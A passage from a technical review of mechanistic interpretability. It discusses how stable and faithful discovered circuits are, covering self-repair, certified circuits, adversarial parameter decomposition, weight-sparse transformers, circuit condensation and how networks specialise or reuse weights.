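Weak circuits can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. But the copying circuits may also agree about as often as chance predicts. If two circuits each have accuracy p and their errors are unrelated, they agree on p² + (1 − p)² of examples. For the copying circuits in the four larger models, whose average accuracies were 88% to 96%, that gives 79% to 92%. The observed agreement was about the same, 78% to 93%, though the researchers took it as support for a shared mechanism. Their better evidence is that connections found for one band help on all the others.

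The real disagreement is therefore small, and concerns circuits that usually succeed together but fail on different examples. These circuits may well share the mechanism behind their successes, but one can't be relied on to predict the other's mistakes. Yavuz's results don't resolve the disagreement, because a group of neurons that can change an answer may not be able to produce the right one on its own.

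Rewording a task may change which mechanisms a network uses. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Because the number of templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. But low overlap alone can't establish that the mechanisms differ, as the word-frequency experiment showed. To establish that, one would have to test each group's circuits on the other group's sentences.

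Results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that whether a connection is indispensable can depend on which wordings the experimenter counts as one task. When they barred their search from using the three connections whose joint removal breaks indirect object identification in GPT-2, it found no circuit for the task with accuracy above 80%. But when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks, the search found sparse, accurate circuits for each without those connections.

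### How the score affects the result

Small differences in how a faithfulness score is defined can decide which circuits look valid. In a common version, Wu and colleagues measure how much the preference for the right answer changes between an altered input and the original, both in the circuit and in the full model. They then divide the circuit's change by the full model's, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

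If the full model's preference changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.10/0.02 = 5, which looks much worse, even though the absolute gap between circuit and model has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores on single examples mostly occur when the full model barely responds, and they consider this variation largely harmless. An average of the scores can still mislead, because a few such examples may dominate it.

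A circuit's score also depends on how the evaluation treats unselected connections. Many evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any one of them, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the connections shared by all five conditions scored 85 percentage points higher under this rule than when the researchers kept only the connections ACDC had selected.

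### When other parts take over

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a network compensate for an ablation. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier reports of it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that do little for indirect object identification until an experimenter ablates the heads that normally supply the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the "Hydra effect", in which another component takes over the function of an ablated head or layer.

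The three-unit network shows how this distorts a test of necessity. If B instead outputs x minus A's signal, then when x = 1, A outputs 1, B outputs 0 and the total is 2. Removing A raises B's output to 1 and leaves the total at 2, so A looks unnecessary even though it had been supplying the entire signal. Removing B after A does change the total, which makes B look essential, but B normally does nothing. A search that removes one part at a time could discard A first and return a circuit of B and C.

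The circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it considers the heads within each layer. When Chen and colleagues changed that order and kept the threshold fixed, the resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

One remedy is to remove A while holding B at the value it had in the intact network. The total then drops to 0, which shows A's contribution. Removing A and B together also breaks the task, but it would do so whether B is a backup or both paths are always active. Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are always active. Their searches are weak evidence for this, because a mask that removes 97% of a model's connections could trigger backups just as removing a single head does. Measurements on the intact model would be stronger evidence.

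### Reporting more than one circuit

The simplest response is to repeat the search and report how much the results vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A part's importance score is an average over examples, so a new sample gives a slightly different score. Because a cut-off on the scores decides which parts are kept, small changes in scores can produce a very different circuit. They recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement, running the whole search on each, and reporting the overlap between the circuits. They drew 100 datasets in their own experiments. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches and keeping only the connections that most of them select.

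A better scoring method can also reduce the variation. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from its altered version to the original. For each signal in the network, it averages the slope of the output with respect to that signal over these steps, then multiplies the average by the signal's total change. Suppose the slope is 3 during the first half, while the signal stays still, and 0 during the second half, while the signal rises by 4. EAP-IG gives the signal a score of 1.5 × 4 = 6, even though the signal's change did not affect the output. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the signal's change at that step, giving 3 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. When they repeated the search on new samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

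Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. Their method, which can use any circuit search, deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A part enters the circuit only if the search almost certainly selects it in more than a fraction τ of such runs.

The guarantee comes from a simple observation. Suppose someone changes r of the examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them, and the change makes no difference. The share of runs that select a part can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it began above τ, it stays above one half as long as

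r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the usual settings in the image experiments, the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering changes to five would require p = 0.9, so each run would see only about a tenth of the data. The guarantee is only that the majority decision stays the same. The share could still drop below 95% after the change, and a new certification could then leave the part out.

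Certified circuits were often smaller. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30%. In an image classifier, certified circuits for single classes reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. The image results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that predicts that class too often would also score well.

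The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the ablation method, the evaluation score or most of the other choices that Mahale varied. It also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. In the original three-unit network, a search that always prefers A is perfectly stable but never finds B. If the search instead picks A in half the runs and B in the other half, neither reaches 95%, so the certified circuit contains only C and can't do the task. Keeping only the shared parts also lost accuracy in the copying experiments, where the connections common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. The largest model had the lowest recovery.

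Another response is to accept the whole set of equivalent circuits as the explanation. For the three-unit network, "C, together with A or B" describes everything that can produce the answer, and this description is unique even though neither circuit is. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one valid realisation among many. Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if people can use an explanation to predict and control behaviour. They draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but give the same predictions.

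One circuit from the set is enough for some purposes but not for others. Either circuit is enough to predict correctly that the three-unit network will answer "yes" when x = 1. But an engineer who knew only about A and C, and wanted to stop the network from answering "yes", might delete A and find that nothing had changed. How far the set can be trusted also depends on the tests its circuits have passed, because repeated searches can return several circuits that mask training created rather than found.

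## When single weights are the wrong parts

Every mask described so far keeps or removes parts that come with the architecture, such as weights, neurons, heads or connections. If a network spreads two functions over the same weights, no mask over weights can separate them. Researchers have tried dividing the weights in other ways and training networks whose functions share fewer weights.

### How functions come to share weights

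Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, an arrangement they call superposition. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across several neurons instead of a neuron to itself. Two neurons can hold three features in this way, with the patterns

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect the first feature, a later unit multiplies the neurons' activity by the first pattern, entry by entry, and adds the results. The sum is 1 if only the first feature is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, so replacing negative sums with zero makes the unit respond only to the first feature. If the first two features occur together, the sum falls to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

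Shared weights can defeat a mask even when there are no more features than neurons. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and the weights

W = [3 1; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose function A has to turn the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), and function B has to turn (1, −1) into (2, −2). The layer does both. Function A needs every weight, because the first output reaches 4 only as 3 + 1 and the second only as 1 + 3. A mask that preserves A must keep all four weights, and so it preserves B as well.

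The same matrix is also a sum of two others:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The matrix [2 2; 2 2] adds the two inputs and sends twice the total to both outputs. The matrix [1 −1; −1 1] subtracts the second input from the first and sends the difference to the first output and its negative to the second. For the input (1, 1), the difference is zero, so function A depends only on [2 2; 2 2]. For (1, −1), the total is zero, so function B depends only on [1 −1; −1 1]. Subtracting [1 −1; −1 1] from W therefore removes B and leaves A intact, while all four weights remain nonzero. Both matrices are rank-one, meaning each computes a single number from the input and multiplies a fixed output pattern by it.

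An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes interference weights, which result from crowding many features into a layer. Features in a transformer affect each other through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so two features that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them. Anyone reading the weights could mistake that weight for part of a mechanism.

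Researchers disagree about how badly superposition affects masks over neurons. They often replace neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a layer's activity using a few entries from a long learned list. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give an equally sparse description, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. Neuron masks may therefore work better than the theory of superposition suggests, though even when few neurons are active, the weights between them may serve more than one function.

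### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a language model's weights into rank-one pieces. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product is a subcomponent that reads the input pattern v and writes the output pattern u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for functions in superposition.

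A second network takes in the model's internal signals and gives every piece an importance g, from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. It needs the surrounding text to do this well. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applied an earlier version of the method, gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If importance depended only on the signal at one word, a piece would get the same score at both occurrences of "bank", even though the second is probably more relevant to what comes next. Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, the importance network has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

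The importances determine how far each piece may be ablated. Its mask is

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be on, off or anything in between, and the model's output should stay the same whatever the combination. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses some random values of r and some adversarial ones, which gradient ascent chooses to change the output as much as possible.

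Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together. It penalizes both changes in the output under these masks and importance itself, so that few pieces count as necessary at any position. In the small example, if W is divided into its four separate weights, either input needs all four. If W is divided into [2 2; 2 2] and [1 −1; −1 1], each input needs only one piece, so the importance penalty favours this division, which separates A from B. A further penalty penalizes one piece that matters half the time slightly more than two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time. Without it, a piece could combine two unrelated functions that never occur together.

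Partial ablation rules out pieces that merely memorize the model's outputs. Each training text could have its own piece, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that text, with all the other pieces marked as unimportant. The output would match perfectly with only the right piece switched on, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from them. Switching some of the other pieces back on would ruin the output.

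Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to 24 weight matrices in a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 had non-zero importance at each position. Many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. They also span attention heads. Ablating a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent words, a behaviour that several heads in the layer share. A mask over whole heads would therefore also have missed this piece.

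The decomposition is far from exact. The model's loss on new text rises from 2.71 to 2.94 when only the pieces of non-zero importance are switched on, and the model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The adversarial results depend heavily on how long the search runs. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still strongly affect the output.

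### Comparison with transcoders, and an edit by hand

A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer trained to reproduce an MLP's computation with a few readable features. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once with either transcoders or the important VPD pieces. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or active parameters.

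This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD is trained to produce the right final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them did better than VPD under the conditions used in their training. One type, trained with the original model's signals as input at every layer, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder instead received signals that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, this type raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions. The transcoders had apparently adapted to a particular replacement procedure as well as learning to imitate the MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a related fault in transcoders trained on a toy model whose true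 circuit was known. Transcoders that write to several layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers.

VPD pieces were less reproducible than ordinary transcoder features. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated each method from new random starts and matched every part to its closest counterpart in the other run. The patterns that VPD pieces read and write had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces and 0.81 for transcoders trained to match each layer. Several decompositions may be equally good, as with circuits, but the result makes it harder to treat any one piece as a fixed component of the model.

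The strongest practical use that Bushnaq and colleagues report is an edit to the weights. Several pieces in the third layer's MLP respond almost exclusively to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers replaced the output pattern of one of these pieces with one that raises the probability of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Colons elsewhere kept most of their normal effect, which they would not have done under a rule that put "o" after every colon.

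Bushnaq and colleagues compared their hand edit with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a weight matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more in other text. The researchers acknowledge picking emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them, so the edit shows that such control is possible but not how often it would work.

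Larger models have been difficult for VPD. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models. They then showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 20% of the time for VPD pieces, which is chance, and 62% for pieces from their own method. That method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output. Adding this local objective to VPD improved its pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai dropped VPD's ablation losses because these had mixed or negative effects, so the more readable pieces were trained without the losses meant to make them faithful.

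### Testing the criticism of learned masks

Bushnaq and colleagues think the subnetworks found by learned masks are unlikely to be real mechanisms. If the parts outside a mask were irrelevant, switching some of them partly back on should do no harm, but the usual training doesn't test for this.

Their main example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers kept the VPD pieces fixed and learned new importances for this one prediction, first with ordinary masks and then with random and adversarial ones. The table gives the probability of "her" for each result.

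| Pieces kept | Others off | Others partly on, at random | Others partly on, adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from ordinary masking | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, from adversarial masking | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two short paths. One carries information about gender forward from "princess", and the other uses the verb "lost" to favour a pronoun. But they are a poor account of everything that determines the prediction. Suppose one piece outside these six adds 5 to the score for "his" and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so an ordinary mask can drop them, but switching only the first back on changes the model's answer to "his". A complete explanation therefore has to include the piece that subtracts 5.

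The six pieces still matter to the model's prediction. Ablating just one of them from the intact model, one that writes the gender information, changes the top prediction to "his". The two paths are also the strongest in the 150-piece graph. The six pieces are better evidence of how the model arrives at "her" than of why it ranks every other word lower.

The table also weakens the claim that a small subnetwork works only when everything else is fully off. Restoring the other pieces at random raised the probability of "her" to 0.969, and only a deliberately chosen combination made the subnetwork fail on that sentence. On a similar sentence about a lady, however, the probability fell from 0.895 to 0.275.

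An adversarial search can also break a sound explanation. If half of 100 inactive pieces each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1, together they contribute nothing, but a search that switches off only the negative ones raises the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a case like this, which is why their general evaluation makes the search use the same values of r on many texts at once. A search on a single sentence can exploit quirks of that sentence, so the drop from 0.895 to almost zero may overstate how much the six pieces leave out.

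Researchers also haven't agreed on how much adversarial pressure a real mechanism should withstand. The 150-piece graph also lost probability under the search, and VPD's general importances failed badly when the search ran longer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the combinations that someone might realistically use when studying or editing the model. They also treat scores above the full model's as a warning sign in small graphs, but the 150-piece graph scores above the full model too, with a probability of 1.000 for "her".

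Their conclusion about earlier subnetworks is thus reasonable, but they didn't test it directly. The princess graph explains a single prediction, while most weight masks have to work on a whole dataset, so they are less likely to depend on accidents of one sentence. But a dataset-wide mask can still omit parts that cancel each other out. An experimenter could check for this by restoring the removed weights at random strengths, then at strengths chosen adversarially on one set of examples and tested on another. A milder test would be to run the subnetworks for two tasks together and see whether both tasks still work, as they should if the explanations can be combined.

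### Training networks that come apart

Another way to deal with superposition is to discourage it during training. Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, in which each neuron has so few connections that it can't easily spread a feature over many others. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains. They also limit activity, leaving about a quarter of the values non-zero at each masked location.

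Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. The mask covered neurons, attention channels, and the points where each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained the mask with a straight-through gradient to reduce both the task loss and the number of parts. They then chose the cut-off that left the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final scores, but said they were unsure whether this is justified in general.

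Nearly all weights in a dense model are non-zero, and circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Some of the sparse models' circuits are small enough to describe completely, like the quotation-mark circuit, which has nine connections. Another, with seven nodes and four connections, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In this circuit, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

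From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and its errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close too many, also as predicted. Tests like these are more convincing than the circuit's size, because they use inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.

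Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and they handle weights scattered at random inefficiently. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. Even so, Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train special models as a drawback accepted to get clean circuits without interference weights.

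Sparse training doesn't guarantee that pruning recovers the true mechanism. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a stricter test than mean ablation, one that replaces each removed part with values it takes on other texts. Some parts also have roles outside the task. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori reproduced Gao and colleagues' main results in 2026 but presented evidence that the pruned circuits misrepresent what the models compute. Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to ordinary masks applies here too, since a mask can still wrongly leave out parts of a sparse network.

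### Concentrating a circuit after training

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes an ordinary trained model until one behaviour runs through fewer connections. It treats each attention head and each MLP as one part, which gives 2,041 possible connections in GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. To remove a connection, it replaces the values the connection carries with values from an altered prompt.

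Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by a gradient score.
2. Remove the lowest 30%.
3. Train a low-rank adapter so that the reduced network matches the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the result only if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 0.05 and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, has risen by no more than 5%.

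If a round fails, the procedure restores the previous state and tries a cut half as large, down to 5% of the connections. Training on output probabilities instead of correct answers is meant to stop the adapter from learning the task from scratch through the remaining connections.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 cases, condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unchanged models. The average reduction was 8.1-fold and the largest was 316-fold. The same loop without the adapter produced larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the gain came from changing the weights. Condensing indirect object identification made its circuit about 16 times smaller in a later search, but circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size.

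If a circuit is small enough, testing every subset of its connections shows whether any are unnecessary, though not whether the circuit is the only one that meets the accuracy standard. Senthil Kumar did this for the 19 runs that ended with at most 13 connections. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that met the standard. In the worst case, 3 of 12 connections were enough. The smallest matching circuit from an unchanged model had 68 connections, far too many to test this way.

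Condensation raised perplexity on a separate collection of text by a median of 9%, despite the 5% limit on the text used during the procedure. In one small Qwen model, the circuit for completing Python documentation was more than twice as large as the one EAP-IG found. Condensation also reduces the number of parts without explaining what happens inside them. It counts a whole MLP as one part, so even a circuit of three connections can contain components whose functions are in superposition.

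### Whether the findings carry over

A network trained to be sparse might solve a task differently from an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two work similarly. The same pieces of text tend to be easy or hard for both, and dense models of similar ability also close too few brackets when lists are long, as the sparse models do. These shared mistakes are only suggestive, because a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

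To connect the sparse and dense models more closely, they trained one of each together, with "bridges" that translate activity between them at every layer. In the sparse model, they altered a signal that distinguishes double from single quotation marks, then carried the change across to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon worked less well. These results show that the dense model contains usable information about the quotation mark and that the bridge can change it, but not that the dense model computes this information with the same small circuit, especially since training had pushed the two models to agree.

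Condensed circuits are more likely to describe the original model, because they start from its weights. They gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of new examples, and the circuits that EAP-IG found in the unchanged models usually contained all of the condensed circuits' connections. In 10 of 11 cases, condensed circuits also predicted which examples the original would get wrong better than EAP-IG circuits of equal size.

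But a condensed circuit can also fit an explanation better than the original model does. Earlier researchers had assigned roles to 26 heads in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, including heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. Senthil Kumar changed the signal from those heads in a way that should reverse the answer. The answer reversed in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model, probably because training had removed or weakened other routes to the answer in the condensed circuit. Explaining GPT-2 itself therefore requires repeating the intervention in the unmodified model and accounting for the cases in which the answer doesn't change.

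## How trained networks divide a task among their weights

A network that performs several functions could use different weights for each function, and the same weights each time it repeats one. Csordás and colleagues call these properties specialisation and reuse. To compute a·b and (c + d)·e, a network with both properties would add with one set of weights and use another set for both multiplications. Training on either product would then improve both. Most evidence on whether networks work this way comes from masks trained between 2020 and 2024 on networks that are small by present standards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied related questions about translation, robot navigation and fine-tuned language models.

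### Adding twice with different weights

To test for specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. In a feedforward network, which processes its input in a single pass, the subnetwork for addition was 100% accurate on additions and 0% accurate on multiplications. This subnetwork tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication. Without the addition subnetwork, the network still got 69% of multiplications right, but without the multiplication subnetwork it got only 20% of additions right. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between, so the specialisation was only partial.

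The test for reuse required networks to perform the same operation twice. They received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to give a + b and c + d at separate outputs. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other pair set to zero, so it could in principle have used the same hidden weights for both sums. The table gives the accuracy on each sum; guessing would be right 1% of the time.

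| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | Recurrent, a + b | Recurrent, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subnetwork for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Its complement | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Subnetwork for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Its complement | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Both networks had learned addition twice, with largely different weights. Some of this separation was unavoidable, because the two pairs use different input and output units. When Csordás and colleagues kept the outer-layer weights that the full task needs and removed only the hidden weights for a + b, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 7% on a + b and 62% on c + d, so its two adders were not cleanly separated. The recurrent network's accuracy fell to 16% on a + b but was 97% on c + d, so its adders were more separate.

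### Measuring overlap

A direct way to compare two subnetworks is to count the weights they share. Csordás and colleagues use two measures:

IoU (intersection over union) = weights in both masks / weights in at least one mask

IoMin (intersection over minimum) = weights in both masks / weights in the smaller mask

The measures can differ widely when the masks differ in size. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition needed 100 weights and multiplication needed those same 100 plus 280 others, the IoMin would be 1 because multiplication would reuse every weight that addition uses, but the IoU would be only 100/380 = 0.26.

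Csordás and colleagues warn that a weak penalty on mask size can make functions seem to share more weights than they do, and that networks too small for their task share more weights than larger ones. As a reference point, when they searched twice for the weights that recognise the same pair of image classes, the two masks had an average IoU of 0.93.

They also checked that their method could detect reuse. After training a network on the two sums, they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so the hidden layers could no longer tell the pairs apart. The masks for the two sums then shared almost all their hidden weights.

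### Why networks might not reuse weights

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing information to the right place. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring c and d to the weights that add a and b, in the format those weights take as input, and then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network can move information only through its weights, which also transform it. Learning to deliver both pairs in the same format may be harder than learning a second adder. Attention solves only part of this problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it could use one multiplier for both products in a·b + c·d. But in a·b·c, the second multiplication uses the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

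The copying check fits this account, since the hidden layers shared their weights once the experimenters supplied the routing by hand. But it doesn't show that routing was too hard to learn. Sharing may have had no advantage during training, because two adders fit the data as well as one and the network had room for both.

A further experiment is consistent with both explanations. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. They gave the network a new first layer for each task, which could undo the shuffling and let the network reuse all of its later layers. They also froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used. The tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while free weights remained, and sharing rose as those ran out. It also rose when the mask for a new task was initially set to strongly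 favor old weights. The network could therefore reuse more weights than it did under ordinary training.

### Rules or patterns

A network that lacks reusable parts may do poorly on new combinations of familiar things. SCAN tests for this with artificial commands. For example, "jump twice" should produce "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training commands contain "jump" only by itself, while the test commands combine it with other words. Networks usually fail this test. They might have learned the right rules without learning that "jump" works like "walk", or learned no general rules.

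To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained networks on a random sample of all the commands, including combinations with "jump", then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted set. Because that set still contains examples of every rule, they expected a subnetwork made of reusable rules to handle the combinations too. Accuracy on the combinations fell steeply in both a recurrent network and a transformer. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". Masks trained on easy problems in five areas of mathematics, such as sorting and differentiation, also did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations.

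This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the size penalty removes any weight that the restricted examples don't need. Suppose a network has a general rule for "jump", but only a few of the rule's weights are needed when the command is a single word. The mask would keep only those few, and the general rule would no longer work, even though the full network had been using it. The experiment shows that the combinations depend on additional weights, but these could belong either to separate patterns or to one rule that needs more weights to handle combinations.

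The image experiments have a similar weakness. The researchers trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that weights used only for the tenth would disappear. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. When the missing class was airplanes, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue. This is good evidence that networks contain class-specific feature detectors, which is surprising given how much image classes are thought to share. But training also slightly favored masks that suppressed the missing class as an answer, since that answer was always wrong in the training data. The drops may therefore overstate how many weights serve only one class.

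### Subroutines within a single task

Lepori and colleagues looked for specialisation within a single task. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a task into subroutines and performs each with its own subnetwork. A network could instead compare each input with stored templates of whole combinations of features. Behaviour alone can't show which method a network uses, because a system might represent colour and shape separately and still label a blue circle red if it has learned that blue is rare.

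Besides the odd-one-out puzzle about shapes that lie inside and touch one another, the researchers used image puzzles that combined one of these two conditions with the number of shapes. The sentence puzzles required a verb to agree with its subject, or a pronoun such as "himself" to agree with the noun it refers to. The researchers trained three networks for each puzzle and searched each network three times for each subroutine.

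Every type of subnetwork did better at its own subroutine than at the other, but masks over untrained ResNet50s gave a similar result, which weakens this evidence. The ablation test was more informative. The table shows where removing a subnetwork reduced performance on its own subroutine significantly more than on the other, and where the result differed significantly from an untrained network's, both at the 5% level.

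| Network and puzzle | Subroutine removed | More harm to its own subroutine | Different from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and touching | Inside | No | No |
| | Touching | No | No |
| ResNet50, inside and number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50, touching and number | Touching | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | No | No |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
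| | Verb | No | Yes |
| BERT-Small, pronoun and noun | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| | Noun | Yes | Yes |

The ResNet50 results therefore don't support separate subroutines for "inside and touching", the puzzle that Lepori and colleagues use to introduce their method. But the data can't rule them out, because the sample was very small and one of the three networks had learned this puzzle to only 75.9% accuracy. In a wider version of ResNet50, two of the six ablation results were significant. The evidence for separate subroutines is strongest for the language model and for some pairs of visual conditions. In the puzzle about touching and number, the network seems to have used a compact subnetwork to check for touching, while spreading the check on number more widely across its weights.

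Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language but not in vision. It could also make the subnetworks very small. In one pretrained BERT-Small, the subnetwork that checked for a singular subject had about 8,500 of the 12.8 million weights, while the smallest one in a network without pretraining had about 324,000. Language and vision may differ because predicting words in ordinary text already requires distinguishing singular from plural nouns. The image networks were pretrained to match altered copies of the same picture, which doesn't require separating "inside" from "touching". Pretraining also had a drawback, since two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the puzzle with singular pronouns.

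Lepori and colleagues measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU) in one ResNet50 trained on "inside and number". Repeated searches for "inside" had an IoU of at least 0.96 with each other in every layer, while repeated searches for "number" had an IoU between 0.13 and 0.52. The IoU between the two subroutines was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and up to 0.32 in the final ones. Lepori and colleagues take this low overlap as further evidence of separate subroutines. But the masks kept roughly 27% and 15% of the weights, and two random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11. The overlap therefore suggests that the two subnetworks are unrelated rather than that the network keeps them apart.

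### Two senses of compositional

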